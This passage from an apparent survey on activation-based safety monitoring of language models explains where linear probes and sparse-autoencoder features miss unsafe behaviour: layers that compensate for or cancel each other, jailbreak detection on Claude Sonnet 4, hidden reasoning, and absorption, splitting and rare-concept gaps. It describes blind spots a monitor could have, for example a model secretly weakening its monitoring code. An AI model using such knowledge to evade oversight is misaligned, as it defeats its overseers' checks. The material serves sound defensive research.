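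Their definition starts from a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, for example all linear probes. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V achieves when it guesses Y without seeing anything, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest when it sees X. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer. The usable information is the difference:

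I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals classical mutual information. For smaller sets, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, so computation can create usable information. For a yes-or-no property that holds half the time, a probe that is right 90% of the time and has accurate confidence estimates extracts 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

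A small example shows how one layer can contain a property completely while a linear probe gets nothing. Let a be 1 if the user asked the model to delete a file, and b be 1 if the model is about to delete it. The model is disobeying when exactly one of them is 1 (mathematicians call this the parity of two bits). Suppose layer 40 stores a and b as two separate features and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe computes

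score = w₁a + w₂b + c

The two disobedient cases score w₁ + c and w₂ + c. The two obedient ones score c and w₁ + w₂ + c. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so no choice of weights can put both disobedient cases above a threshold and both obedient ones below it. The AUROC, a standard measure of how well a monitor ranks cases, is the chance that the monitor scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Here every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the usable information is zero.

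Now suppose the MLP in layer 41 adds a third feature, d = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when a and b are both 1. The sum a + b − 2d is then 1 in the disobedient cases and 0 in the others, so a linear probe at layer 41 can detect disobedience perfectly. The usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, although the classical information was already 1 bit before the MLP added d.

The same problem arises within a layer if a is stored at one token position and b at another. A monitor that averages a linear probe's raw scores over all positions still computes a linear function of a and b, so it fails in the same way even though it reads the complete cut.

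The example makes monitoring easier in one way, because layer 41 happens to compute the feature that the monitor needs. Training doesn't lead a model to compute a property just because an overseer cares about it. If the model can write its answer without comparing the request with the action, the comparison may never appear as a direction at any layer. A small nonlinear probe could still learn the comparison from a and b, but it would need suitable examples, and a more flexible classifier can more easily fit chance patterns in its training data.

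Developers can measure usable information in practice, whereas classical information is very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries. When developers train probes at different layers and compare their losses, they are in effect estimating where the usable information is. Xu and colleagues prove that for a restricted set of predictors, the error of an estimate from samples typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. This guarantee covers only new data from the same source as the samples, so it doesn't apply to kinds of unsafe behaviour that the samples leave out.

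### Layers that replace or undo each other's work

How much a monitor can read at one layer also depends on how computation is distributed across the layers. If several components can do the same job, a monitor watching only one may miss a process that runs through another.

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this kind of redundancy in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. While the model processed a prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention block with its output on a different prompt. Then they measured how far the score of the model's preferred answer fell and how much each later layer contributed to that score.

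When researchers disabled an attention block, at layer 18 in one case, a later attention block at layer 20 increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads. Some late MLP blocks normally lower the preferred answer's score, and they lowered it less once the earlier block was disabled. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a block that had contributed 1.0 lowered the final score by only about 0.3.

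A monitor of the residual stream can miss a backup that comes after it. If layer 18's contribution is missing and layer 20 supplies a replacement, a probe at layer 19 might not fire, because it reads the stream before the replacement is added. A probe at layer 21 is more likely to fire, because both layers add their results to the same stream. A monitor attached to the output of one attention block doesn't read what other layers add. The Hydra effect also makes it harder to choose what to monitor. Researchers often judge a component's importance by removing it and measuring the change in the output, which underestimates the importance of a component with a good backup.

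A major limitation is that ordinary conversations don't disable attention blocks. The results show that a replacement exists, but not how often an undamaged model switches between the two routes from one input to another. The experiments covered only factual recall and whole layers. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the effect also exists for features, which would matter most for monitoring.

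Later research has also found this kind of compensation in attention layers, and has found that models tolerate having some layers swapped. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report an effect that occurs without any damage. They ran about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through models from seven families and used cosine similarity to compare the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

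Between neighbouring layers, the values averaged around −0.2 in five of the seven families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) and reached −0.4. They would be zero or positive if layers only added new information or reinforced what was there. When two contributions have equal length, a value of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so it isn't a necessary property of transformers. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

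The cancellation is selective, since the next layer almost entirely removes what the previous one wrote in some directions but reinforces it in a smaller set of others. Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as each layer writing candidate features and the next layer removing the unsuitable ones. If so, a probe between the two layers could raise a false alarm over a feature that the model is about to discard. A probe at a later layer could miss a feature that existed for only one layer, even if that layer used it.

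The number of corrections also varies by token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered an average of 12.4, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". In many chat formats, the last token before the model's answer is a line break, and many monitors take their reading there. Whether the corrections harm these monitors is unknown, because the experiments compared whole contributions and did not test any safety monitor. The finding is a reason to check neighbouring layers, but it doesn't imply that single-layer probes are unreliable, because most of what a layer writes survives the next layer.

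### Testing more layers on Claude Sonnet 4

If one layer is a complete cut, reading more of them adds no information in the classical sense, but it can make more information usable. A linear probe on several layers can always ignore all but one by setting the other weights to zero, so with enough training data its best loss on that kind of data can't be worse. It can also do something that a single-layer probe can't. With weights w at layer 41 and −w at layer 40, it computes

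w·h(41) − w·h(40) = w·(what layer 41 added)

This lets it read the contribution of one layer separately, including a feature that the next layer removes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the benefit on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its probe had to detect harmful conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe joined the activations from all layers into one vector and scored each token as the model wrote. Training averaged the scores over windows of 16 tokens, so that a single odd token would not trigger an alarm, and gave most weight to the windows with the highest scores. The labels came from a fine-tuned copy of Claude Sonnet 4 that reads the text of a conversation and estimates whether it is harmful.

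The test set was about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get dangerous information through jailbreaks. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never raised an alarm.

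When the probe read all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, or roughly 100 of the 7,000 conversations. Probes that read every second or every fourth layer let more attacks through. Cunningham and colleagues plot these results without stating the numbers, but they describe the overall benefit of reading many layers as substantial. If the conversations were independent, the standard error of the 1.4% would be about 0.14 percentage points. Conversations by the same attacker tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

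This is good evidence that reading fewer layers worsens performance on this task. It is weaker evidence about monitors that read only one layer, because the smallest probe in the comparison still read a quarter of the layers, which would be 20 in an 80-layer model. The comparison doesn't include a well-chosen single layer, which might do better or worse than an evenly spaced set. A probe that reads more layers also has more weights, so part of the gain could come from a more flexible classifier.

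The result is even harder to extend to other behaviours. Weapons information is visible in the text, and many tokens and layers probably carry traces of it, but deception and sabotage may leave no comparable traces. The labels came from a model that reads text, so the probe had little chance to learn about processes that the text doesn't reveal. The attackers had also collected their jailbreaks beforehand, so the test doesn't show how the probe would perform against someone adapting to it.

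In the same experiments, the researchers averaged the probe's score with that of a small separate language model that read the conversation as text. The pair let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, even though the probe has no information that the text lacks, by the data-processing inequality. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text model's scores than two text models' scores did with each other, which suggests that the activations made different information easy to use.

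### Models that reason in hidden states

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Overseers can read this chain of thought, which also carries results from the upper layers back to the bottom of the model as text. Instead of writing out these steps, some experimental models take the vector from the final layer, sometimes transform it, and feed it back in as the next input. They repeat this for a few steps before answering. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

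With this change, a text monitor loses the intermediate steps. However, much more information can pass from the top of the model to the bottom, because a whole vector passes through where a token carried at most 17 bits. In principle, an activation monitor at a low layer could now detect results from higher layers that would otherwise not have reached it, provided that its classifier can read them in this form.

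Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, measured how much remains readable. They gave a 1-billion-parameter model the same question twice, once plain and once with a user's remark hinting at the correct answer. If the remark changed the model's answer to the suggested one, the model had relied on the hint. The monitor saw only the version with the remark and had to predict whether the model had relied on it. A correct answer alone doesn't show this, because the model might have found the answer without the hint.

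They compared a model that answers directly, one that writes out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, that reason in hidden states. SIM-CoT's training includes a decoder meant to turn each hidden step back into text. Some of the models barely used the hints at first, and CODI's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when someone suggested the correct answer. The researchers therefore trained all four models to rely on hints, after which CODI was right 94.5% of the time with a hint and 54.4% without.

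A probe on the activations at the answer was the best monitor for most models and tasks. It combined evidence from all layers, so its success doesn't show that one layer would be enough. Text monitors did about as well where the written reasoning showed that the model had relied on the hint. In mathematics, the final answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of the cases where the model had relied on the hint, and in only 4% of the others. On general-knowledge questions, where the model can produce a plausible argument for almost any answer, the mismatch rates were 26% and 7%.

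Translating the hidden steps into text partly worked. The logit lens applies the model's own output stage to an intermediate vector to see which words score highest. In mathematics, it recovered enough numbers for a text monitor to perform as well as it did on written reasoning. On the general questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every hidden step.

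The table shows how the probe did on datasets it was not trained on, with the change from its original dataset in brackets. The simple rule predicts reliance whenever the answer matches the hint. All values are AUROC.

| How the model reasons | Mathematics: probe | Mathematics: simple rule | General questions: probe | General questions: simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.67 | 0.88 (−0.06) | 0.60 |
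| Written steps | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.58 | 0.76 (−0.05) | 0.56 |
| Hidden steps (CODI) | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.62 | 0.74 (−0.17) | 0.60 |
| Hidden steps (SIM-CoT) | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.62 | 0.53 (−0.25) | 0.63 |

In mathematics, hidden reasoning lowered the probe's score by only a few points. On the general questions, the probe for SIM-CoT scored close to chance and did worse than the simple rule, even though SIM-CoT's training had tied each hidden step to a written one. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the degree of access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or hidden. That fits the mathematics results well, but the losses on unfamiliar general questions suggest that hidden reasoning can make a probe more fragile. They tested one small model and a behaviour they had trained into it, so neither conclusion can safely be extended to a large model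 that hides its reliance on something without having been deliberately trained to.

### No agreed rule for choosing a layer

Engineers who monitor image networks in cars, drones and robots had already faced the question of which layer to monitor. Early layers in those networks hold fine detail from the raw image, and later layers hold more of its interpretation, so the best layer to monitor depends on what has gone wrong. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) surveyed the methods and found that different layers and techniques did best on different datasets. Researchers had not agreed on any guidelines for choosing between them.

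Some methods in the survey read several layers together. One tool, Dissector, checks whether the layers' outputs point to the same decision. Such methods make the choice of a single layer less critical, but according to the survey they add computing time, which a car or a drone may not have to spare. The added time matters little for a linear probe on a large language model, because the probe needs far less computation than the model. It still matters for monitors that run a large dictionary or a second network at every layer. Their developers have to choose among layers and, like the image engineers, have no general rule for doing so.

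## What a set of learned features leaves out

A monitor built on a sparse autoencoder can detect only the features in the autoencoder's dictionary, even if its developers chose the layer well. Some properties that the model represents have no feature in the dictionary. Others have a feature that doesn't activate on some of the inputs where the property is present, so an alarm based on that feature can pass a test and still miss those inputs.

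### Reconstruction error

Researchers also call the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, "dark matter". A property that appears only in this error can't trigger an alarm based on dictionary features, whatever the threshold.

Larger dictionaries leave less error, but the gains shrink. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve to dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which Shi and colleagues quote as

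unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317)

where m is the number of features. This gives 31% for 16,384 features, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for about a million. According to the formula, no dictionary would get below 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes measured, and it may reflect the training method as much as the model.

The error is partly systematic. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector, and over 90% of its length, with a linear function of the original activation. Shi and colleagues note that the score for predicting the vector ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 between dictionaries. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same texts as smaller ones, so an operator who adds a bigger dictionary as a cross-check gets less independent evidence than its size suggests. But an unusually large error could itself serve as a warning,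 which is one approach to anomaly detection.

Some of the error comes from the training method. The λ penalty makes even correctly identified features too weak. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features can be "dead", meaning they almost never activate. Engels and colleagues propose that activations also contain a dense component, which a small set of features could not reconstruct.

The share of variance a dictionary explains is a poor guide to how much important information it misses. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that used 593 features for a single high-variance direction, although changing that direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. They also describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for concepts into two parts. One part, built from directions that make particular words more likely, held only 6–7% of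 the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, had this effect in only 5% of trials. The result shows that a dictionary could in principle explain 90% of the variance and still miss most of what influences an answer. However, the experiment didn't test whether dictionaries actually leave the influential part out. It also used a proprietary model, and nobody is known to have replicated it.

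### Rare concepts

Training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing typical activations, so a rare concept has almost no influence on what the dictionary learns. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), when they trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) notes that these dictionaries had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. Templeton's team suggested that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens might require a dictionary of a billion features.

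A dictionary can't learn a concept that never appears in its training data. Two published protocols for Gemma-2-2B train each dictionary on 500 million tokens. If a concept occurs independently at an average rate of once per billion tokens, there is a 61% chance that it never appears in that data.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive a threshold for when a concept gets a feature. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a long fixed list. Let p_i be the share of inputs in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. Under some regularity conditions, a dictionary of size m that comes close to the lowest possible error, with a suitable limit on active features, recovers feature i if

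p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i². The number of features covered by the guarantee then grows only as the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large doubles it. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the guarantee requires, but common features still came first.

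The frequencies in this formula come from the dictionary's training data and may differ from those in the monitored traffic. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text and compared them in pairs. In each pair, between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other. A dictionary trained on general web text may therefore lack features that matter when the model works as a coding agent.

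Dictionaries tend to learn common concepts first, which is a problem for safety because ordinary text probably contains very few examples of behavior such as a model secretly weakening the code that monitors it. A dictionary can reach a good average score without a feature for this behavior, which leaves an operator with nothing to attach an alarm to. Shi and colleagues report a synthetic test on data generated from 3,200 known directions with very unequal frequencies. The dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent.

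Specialised autoencoders are one response. Muhamed and colleagues start from a general dictionary and continue training it on text from the domain of interest. For physics, they took a sample of 9,200 tokens and used a search model to find 13.9 million similar tokens in a general web collection. After further training on these, the dictionary's features covered more of the rare physics terms than those of a dictionary trained further on the whole collection. They also tried replacing the average loss with a tilted one:

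L(t) = (1/t) × log( average of e^(t × loss) )

A large t in the tilted loss gives most weight to the examples with the highest reconstruction loss. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2, while the tilted loss at t = 5 is 2.86. This weighting improves recall of rare concepts but reduces precision somewhat.

One practical test used specialised dictionaries to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. This raised accuracy by 12.5% for the group on which the classifier did worst. But the classifier used a model with only 70 million parameters, and gender is a common concept, so the result is weak evidence about rare dangers in large models. The method also requires someone to name the domain and supply a sample, so it can't help with a danger that nobody has thought of.

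### Splitting

One concept can also be spread over several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B that has one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". An alarm for words beginning with L that monitors only one of these features misses the words that begin with the other case.

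Such a split is harmless if the operator notices it. To check for one, a researcher trains a small classifier on the single best feature for the concept, then on the best two, and so on. The researcher scores each classifier by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and reaches 1 when both are perfect. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a dictionary with a built-in hierarchy, follows Chanin and colleagues in counting a split when an added feature raises F1 by more than 0.03.

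Other splits are much harder to spot. In GPT-2 small, a simple yes-or-no property of a sentence was spread over at least ten features, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common theme. If ten features covered equal shares of the cases, a monitor that read two of them would catch about 20%. A concept can be split even if it has no parts. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, generated data with only two true features and found that a dictionary of 1,000 features scored better in training than the best dictionary of two.

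### Absorption

Absorption is more misleading, because the feature for a concept looks complete and works on most inputs. It arises when one property implies another. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word short" as perpendicular directions s and t, each of length 1. On the word "short", the activation is s + t. A dictionary with one feature for each direction rebuilds this activation with two strengths of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. Another dictionary keeps s for all other words but gives "short" the combined direction (s + t)/√2. It rebuilds the activation perfectly with one feature of strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

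Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature, active on 5% of inputs, occur only with another, active on 25%. The dictionary feature for the more general property then did not fire whenever the specific one was active, a fifth of the times it should have.

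The same pattern appears in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Removing feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing everything in it except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

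Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones, and none matched the linear probe. Dictionaries with few active features tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have the reverse.

A safety monitor might raise an alarm when a general feature for "the model is misleading the user" is active. If invented medical citations are common enough to get their own, more specific feature, the alarm may not go off for any of them. These misses cluster in particular kinds of cases, so a test set without those cases will not reveal them.

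Barez and colleagues describe detecting absorption by looking for inputs on which a linear probe for the concept responds strongly, the feature doesn't, and another active feature points partly along the probe's direction. This works, but someone has to label examples and train the probe first, and the operator could then run the probe instead.

How common absorption appears to be also depends on the measure. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts "full absorption" only if all the main features for the concept are practically zero and a single other feature supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. A monitor can fail well before that, because a partly weakened feature may already fall below the alarm threshold.

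### Whether larger dictionaries bring general features back

Peng and colleagues argue that the damage goes away when the dictionary is large enough. In their theory, a small dictionary merges a general feature with its special cases, a medium one has a separate feature for each special case, and a large one recovers both the general feature and the special cases. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for tasks such as search. For some features from one of these models, the table shows what share of the words with each of four beginnings they detected.

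| Dictionary and feature | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 features: "starts with a" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 features: "starts with a" | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 features: "starts with ab" | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 features: "starts with ap" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 features: "starts with as" | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

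The general feature lost most of the words that had gained their own features. Its F1 rose again in much larger dictionaries. The dip also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries have as many features active at once as the largest ones, so they suspect that limits on active features cause most of the splitting. Across three sets of nested concepts (word beginnings, places and species), average F1 at every level was highest with 65,000 or 131,000 features.

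The evidence from language models that generate text is less encouraging. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity is probably not enough to solve the problem. In SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review, absorption got worse in all but one design as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features. The general features might return in larger dictionaries, but developers can't count on that until someone shows it for a generative model.

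### Properties that are not single directions

A dictionary describes every activation as a sum of directions, but a model can store a property as a position on a curve. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week, the months and some years around circles. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary feature points at Monday. Its strength is 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and zero from Wednesday to Saturday, because the dictionary sets negative values to zero. With a threshold of 0.9 it detects only Mondays, and no positive threshold makes it detect all seven days. Two numbers would specify any point on the circle, but the dictionary uses several features, each covering one stretch.

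If a model used such a curve to store its estimate of how closely someone is watching it, an alarm on one feature would cover only part of the range. It is unknown whether safety-relevant properties take this form. Some properties also exist only as a relation between features, like the mismatch between the user's request and the model's action in the earlier file-deletion example. A dictionary could have a perfect feature for the request and another for the action but no feature for the mismatch between them.

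### Features that change from run to run

The features a dictionary learns depend partly on the random weights it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

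Only 30% of the features were shared between training runs of a 131,000-feature dictionary on one layer of Llama 3 8B. The share was 42% for a 32,000-feature dictionary on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. When nine dictionaries were trained for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another run responded to something unrelated. A single training run therefore misses concepts that another run would have found, and an alarm based on one feature may have no equivalent after developers retrain the dictionary.

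Older autoencoders that use a sparsity penalty (λ) shared more features between training runs than newer ones that keep only the k strongest activations. Overlap rose with longer training and fell as dictionary size increased.

Later findings suggest that the overall count overstates the problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the signal needed to rebuild activations and predict text, while the unstable ones respond mostly to rare details of wording. In a synthetic model, different runs recovered the same small subspace but divided it into features differently. This also connects instability with properties that aren't single directions, since a plane has no unique pair of axes. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that about 70% of the directions in those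 with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary.

The features that recur least contribute little on average, which is good news for most research on how models work. This helps a safety monitor less, because those features also tend to fire least often, and a feature with a small average contribution may still have a large effect in the few cases where it matters.

### What a label proves

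Looking at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly shows only cases where it fired. This check would miss any deceptive texts on which a feature labelled "deception" didn't fire, and feature 6510 would pass it easily.

Automatic scoring includes some texts that didn't activate the feature. In the version Paulo and Belrose used, a language model reads a feature's description and has to distinguish 100 texts that activated the feature from 100 that didn't. Suppose a concept occurs in one text in 10,000 and the feature misses half of those texts. A random sample of 100 texts that didn't activate the feature will contain 0.005 misses on average, so the score will almost never reflect the fault.

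Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment that casts more doubt on automatic labelling scores. Korznikov and colleagues froze some of an autoencoder's weights at their random starting values and trained only the rest. The resulting dictionaries scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A feature can also point in the right direction but fail to fire when the property it represents is present. In a toy model with known features, dictionary directions closely matched 22 of them. For 2 of those 22 in a well-trained dictionary, and up to 17 in a degraded one, the matching feature never fired when the property was present. In a real model, a safety-related feature might weaken when the harm occurs. To know what a labelled feature covers, an operator has to measure its recall on varied examples chosen without looking at the feature.

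### How many known concepts a dictionary covers

To measure concept coverage, researchers need a list of concepts that the model represents. Board games provide one because the rules define the state of the board. Karvonen and colleagues studied chess models and measured coverage by how well the best single dictionary feature recognised each board property. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so the activations contained most of the information that the dictionaries missed.

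In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) studied networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next", and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired. The name counted only if it passed the same test on new attempts. The required recall was only 5%, so a feature named "gripper closing" could fail to fire on 95% of the frames in which the gripper closes.

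One of the networks, LingBot-VLA, has a large backbone that processes images and text and a smaller action expert that produces the movements. The researchers trained dictionaries at layers 12, 22 and 30 of the action expert's 36 layers and reported layer 22 because they could name the most concepts there. They left out the backbone because a linear probe there recovered only 7 of 21 concepts. The table shows how many of 74 concepts got a name that still held on new attempts.

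| What the researchers tried to name | Lifting a pot | Pressing a bell |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features, first run | 37 | 16 |
| Dictionary features, second run | 39 | 23 |
| Single activations, positive values | 29 | 12 |
| Single activations, negative values | 22 | 14 |
| Random directions | 14 | 12 |
| Dictionary features with shuffled labels | 0 | 0 |

Coverage was about half on one task and 22–31% on the other, where changing only the random seed added seven concepts. On the bell task, the first run found only four more concepts than random directions did. These figures are for the best of three layers in one part of the network. Coverage would probably be lower in a typical layer, and nobody measured how much a dictionary for the backbone would cover.

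On a physical robot running a different network, π0.5, linear probes could detect every concept on the list, with a median AUROC above 0.99. At the last token of the instruction, the dictionary had named features for 14 concepts in a task with a stove and 6 in one with cups. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dictionary, because a single feature had to reach 90% precision, while a probe can combine all the activations and its AUROC doesn't imply any particular precision. Still, concepts without a named feature were usually present in the network.

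Incomplete coverage did little harm to failure detection. With π0.5 in simulation, a monitor on the named features had an AUROC of 0.991 and raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts, compared with 0.988 and 6% for a monitor on the full activations. A robot's failure affects many concepts at once, so the monitor doesn't need all of them. The monitor was much worse at identifying what had gone wrong. For OpenVLA, a third network, the written diagnosis gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, and Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the list of concepts. Language models may well differ, since an unsafe process could involve only one or two unusual concepts.

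### Dictionaries as discovery tools

When developers already know what they are looking for, a probe usually detects it better than dictionary features do. Kantamneni and colleagues compared ordinary probes with probes that read dictionary features, under conditions such as scarce data, wrong labels and shifted inputs. Shi and colleagues report that the dictionary versions did worse on average in every condition, although they did better on some individual datasets.

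*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) accepts results like these but argues that they concern the wrong kind of task. Because a dictionary doesn't need concepts supplied in advance, researchers can use it to find things they would not have thought to test. The paper's examples include unknown concepts that bias a model's decisions and misleading correlations in a system that predicts health outcomes.

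The robot study supports the view that features found this way can influence a model's behavior. Ahmed and colleagues trained their dictionaries without labels. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, forcing a single named feature of OpenVLA to a high value raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the corresponding direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Directions fitted to labelled examples worked about equally well.

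This argument for dictionaries is convincing within limits, and it suggests using dictionaries and probes together. Developers can search a dictionary for unexpected concepts, collect examples of any that look dangerous, and train a probe for each. Training several dictionaries with different seeds would turn up more candidates, and specialised dictionaries would help in domains that developers already worry about. But a search that finds nothing dangerous is still only weak evidence that the network has no dangerous concepts, for the same reasons that enumerative safety is still not achievable.

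### What newer designs improve

The Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls, is the design that did not follow the trend in SAEBench. It is trained to reconstruct the activation from a short initial list of features, then from a longer list that includes the first, and so on. If a general feature near the start of the list failed to activate on some inputs where it should, the short list would reconstruct those activations less accurately, so absorption improves the training objective less. SAEBench compared over 200 dictionaries of seven designs. At 65,000 features, the Matryoshka design led on five of eight measures, but its reconstruction for a given number of active features was average.

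Some of these measures are unreliable. Chanin later audited six of the benchmark's evaluations and found that, on one measure, a perfect reference dictionary built from known features scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Chanin recommended dropping that measure and another, but didn't examine the absorption score. The Matryoshka design also isn't always better. In one synthetic test with unrelated, equally frequent features, it recovered 0.03% of the known directions, compared with 99.9% for a standard design. That test had no general and specific concepts for the nesting to separate, so the result is better evidence of the design's limits than of how well it works on language.

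A crosscoder learns one list of features for several layers together, so a property that persists through 30 layers can have one entry instead of 30. The clearest measured gain comes from a related design, the cross-layer transcoder. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues traced the paths by which the input influences the output and measured the share, weighted by strength, that ran entirely through known features. That share rose from 37% with a separate dictionary for each layer to 61% with a cross-layer dictionary of the same total size. Part of the increase may come from shorter paths, which have fewer chances to pass through reconstruction error. The remaining 39% passed through reconstruction error, which an alarm on the features can't track.

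Researchers also train crosscoders on two versions of a model, such as before and after additional training, to find features that exist in only one. This could help find newly acquired unsafe behaviour, but later work traced some of these apparently exclusive features to the crosscoder's training objective. A revised objective still isolated the behavioural difference the researchers expected, though nobody has estimated how many of the earlier exclusive features were artefacts.

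## How layers and features are chosen

Developers using a probe, a dictionary or both have to decide which layers to read and which properties to attach alarms to. Nearly every method for choosing them starts from something the developers already have, such as labelled examples, an output they can measure or an older version of the model, and this starting point limits what the method can find.

### The layer sweep

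The usual way to choose a layer is a layer sweep, which involves training a probe at every layer and keeping the one that scores best on held-out examples. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep on models that can call software tools, such as a function that filters job applicants. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict whether it would propose a harmful call. They chose layers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe responses the probe flags and the share of safe ones it lets pass. The chosen layers were 18 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 21 of 34 in Ministral-3-8B and 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

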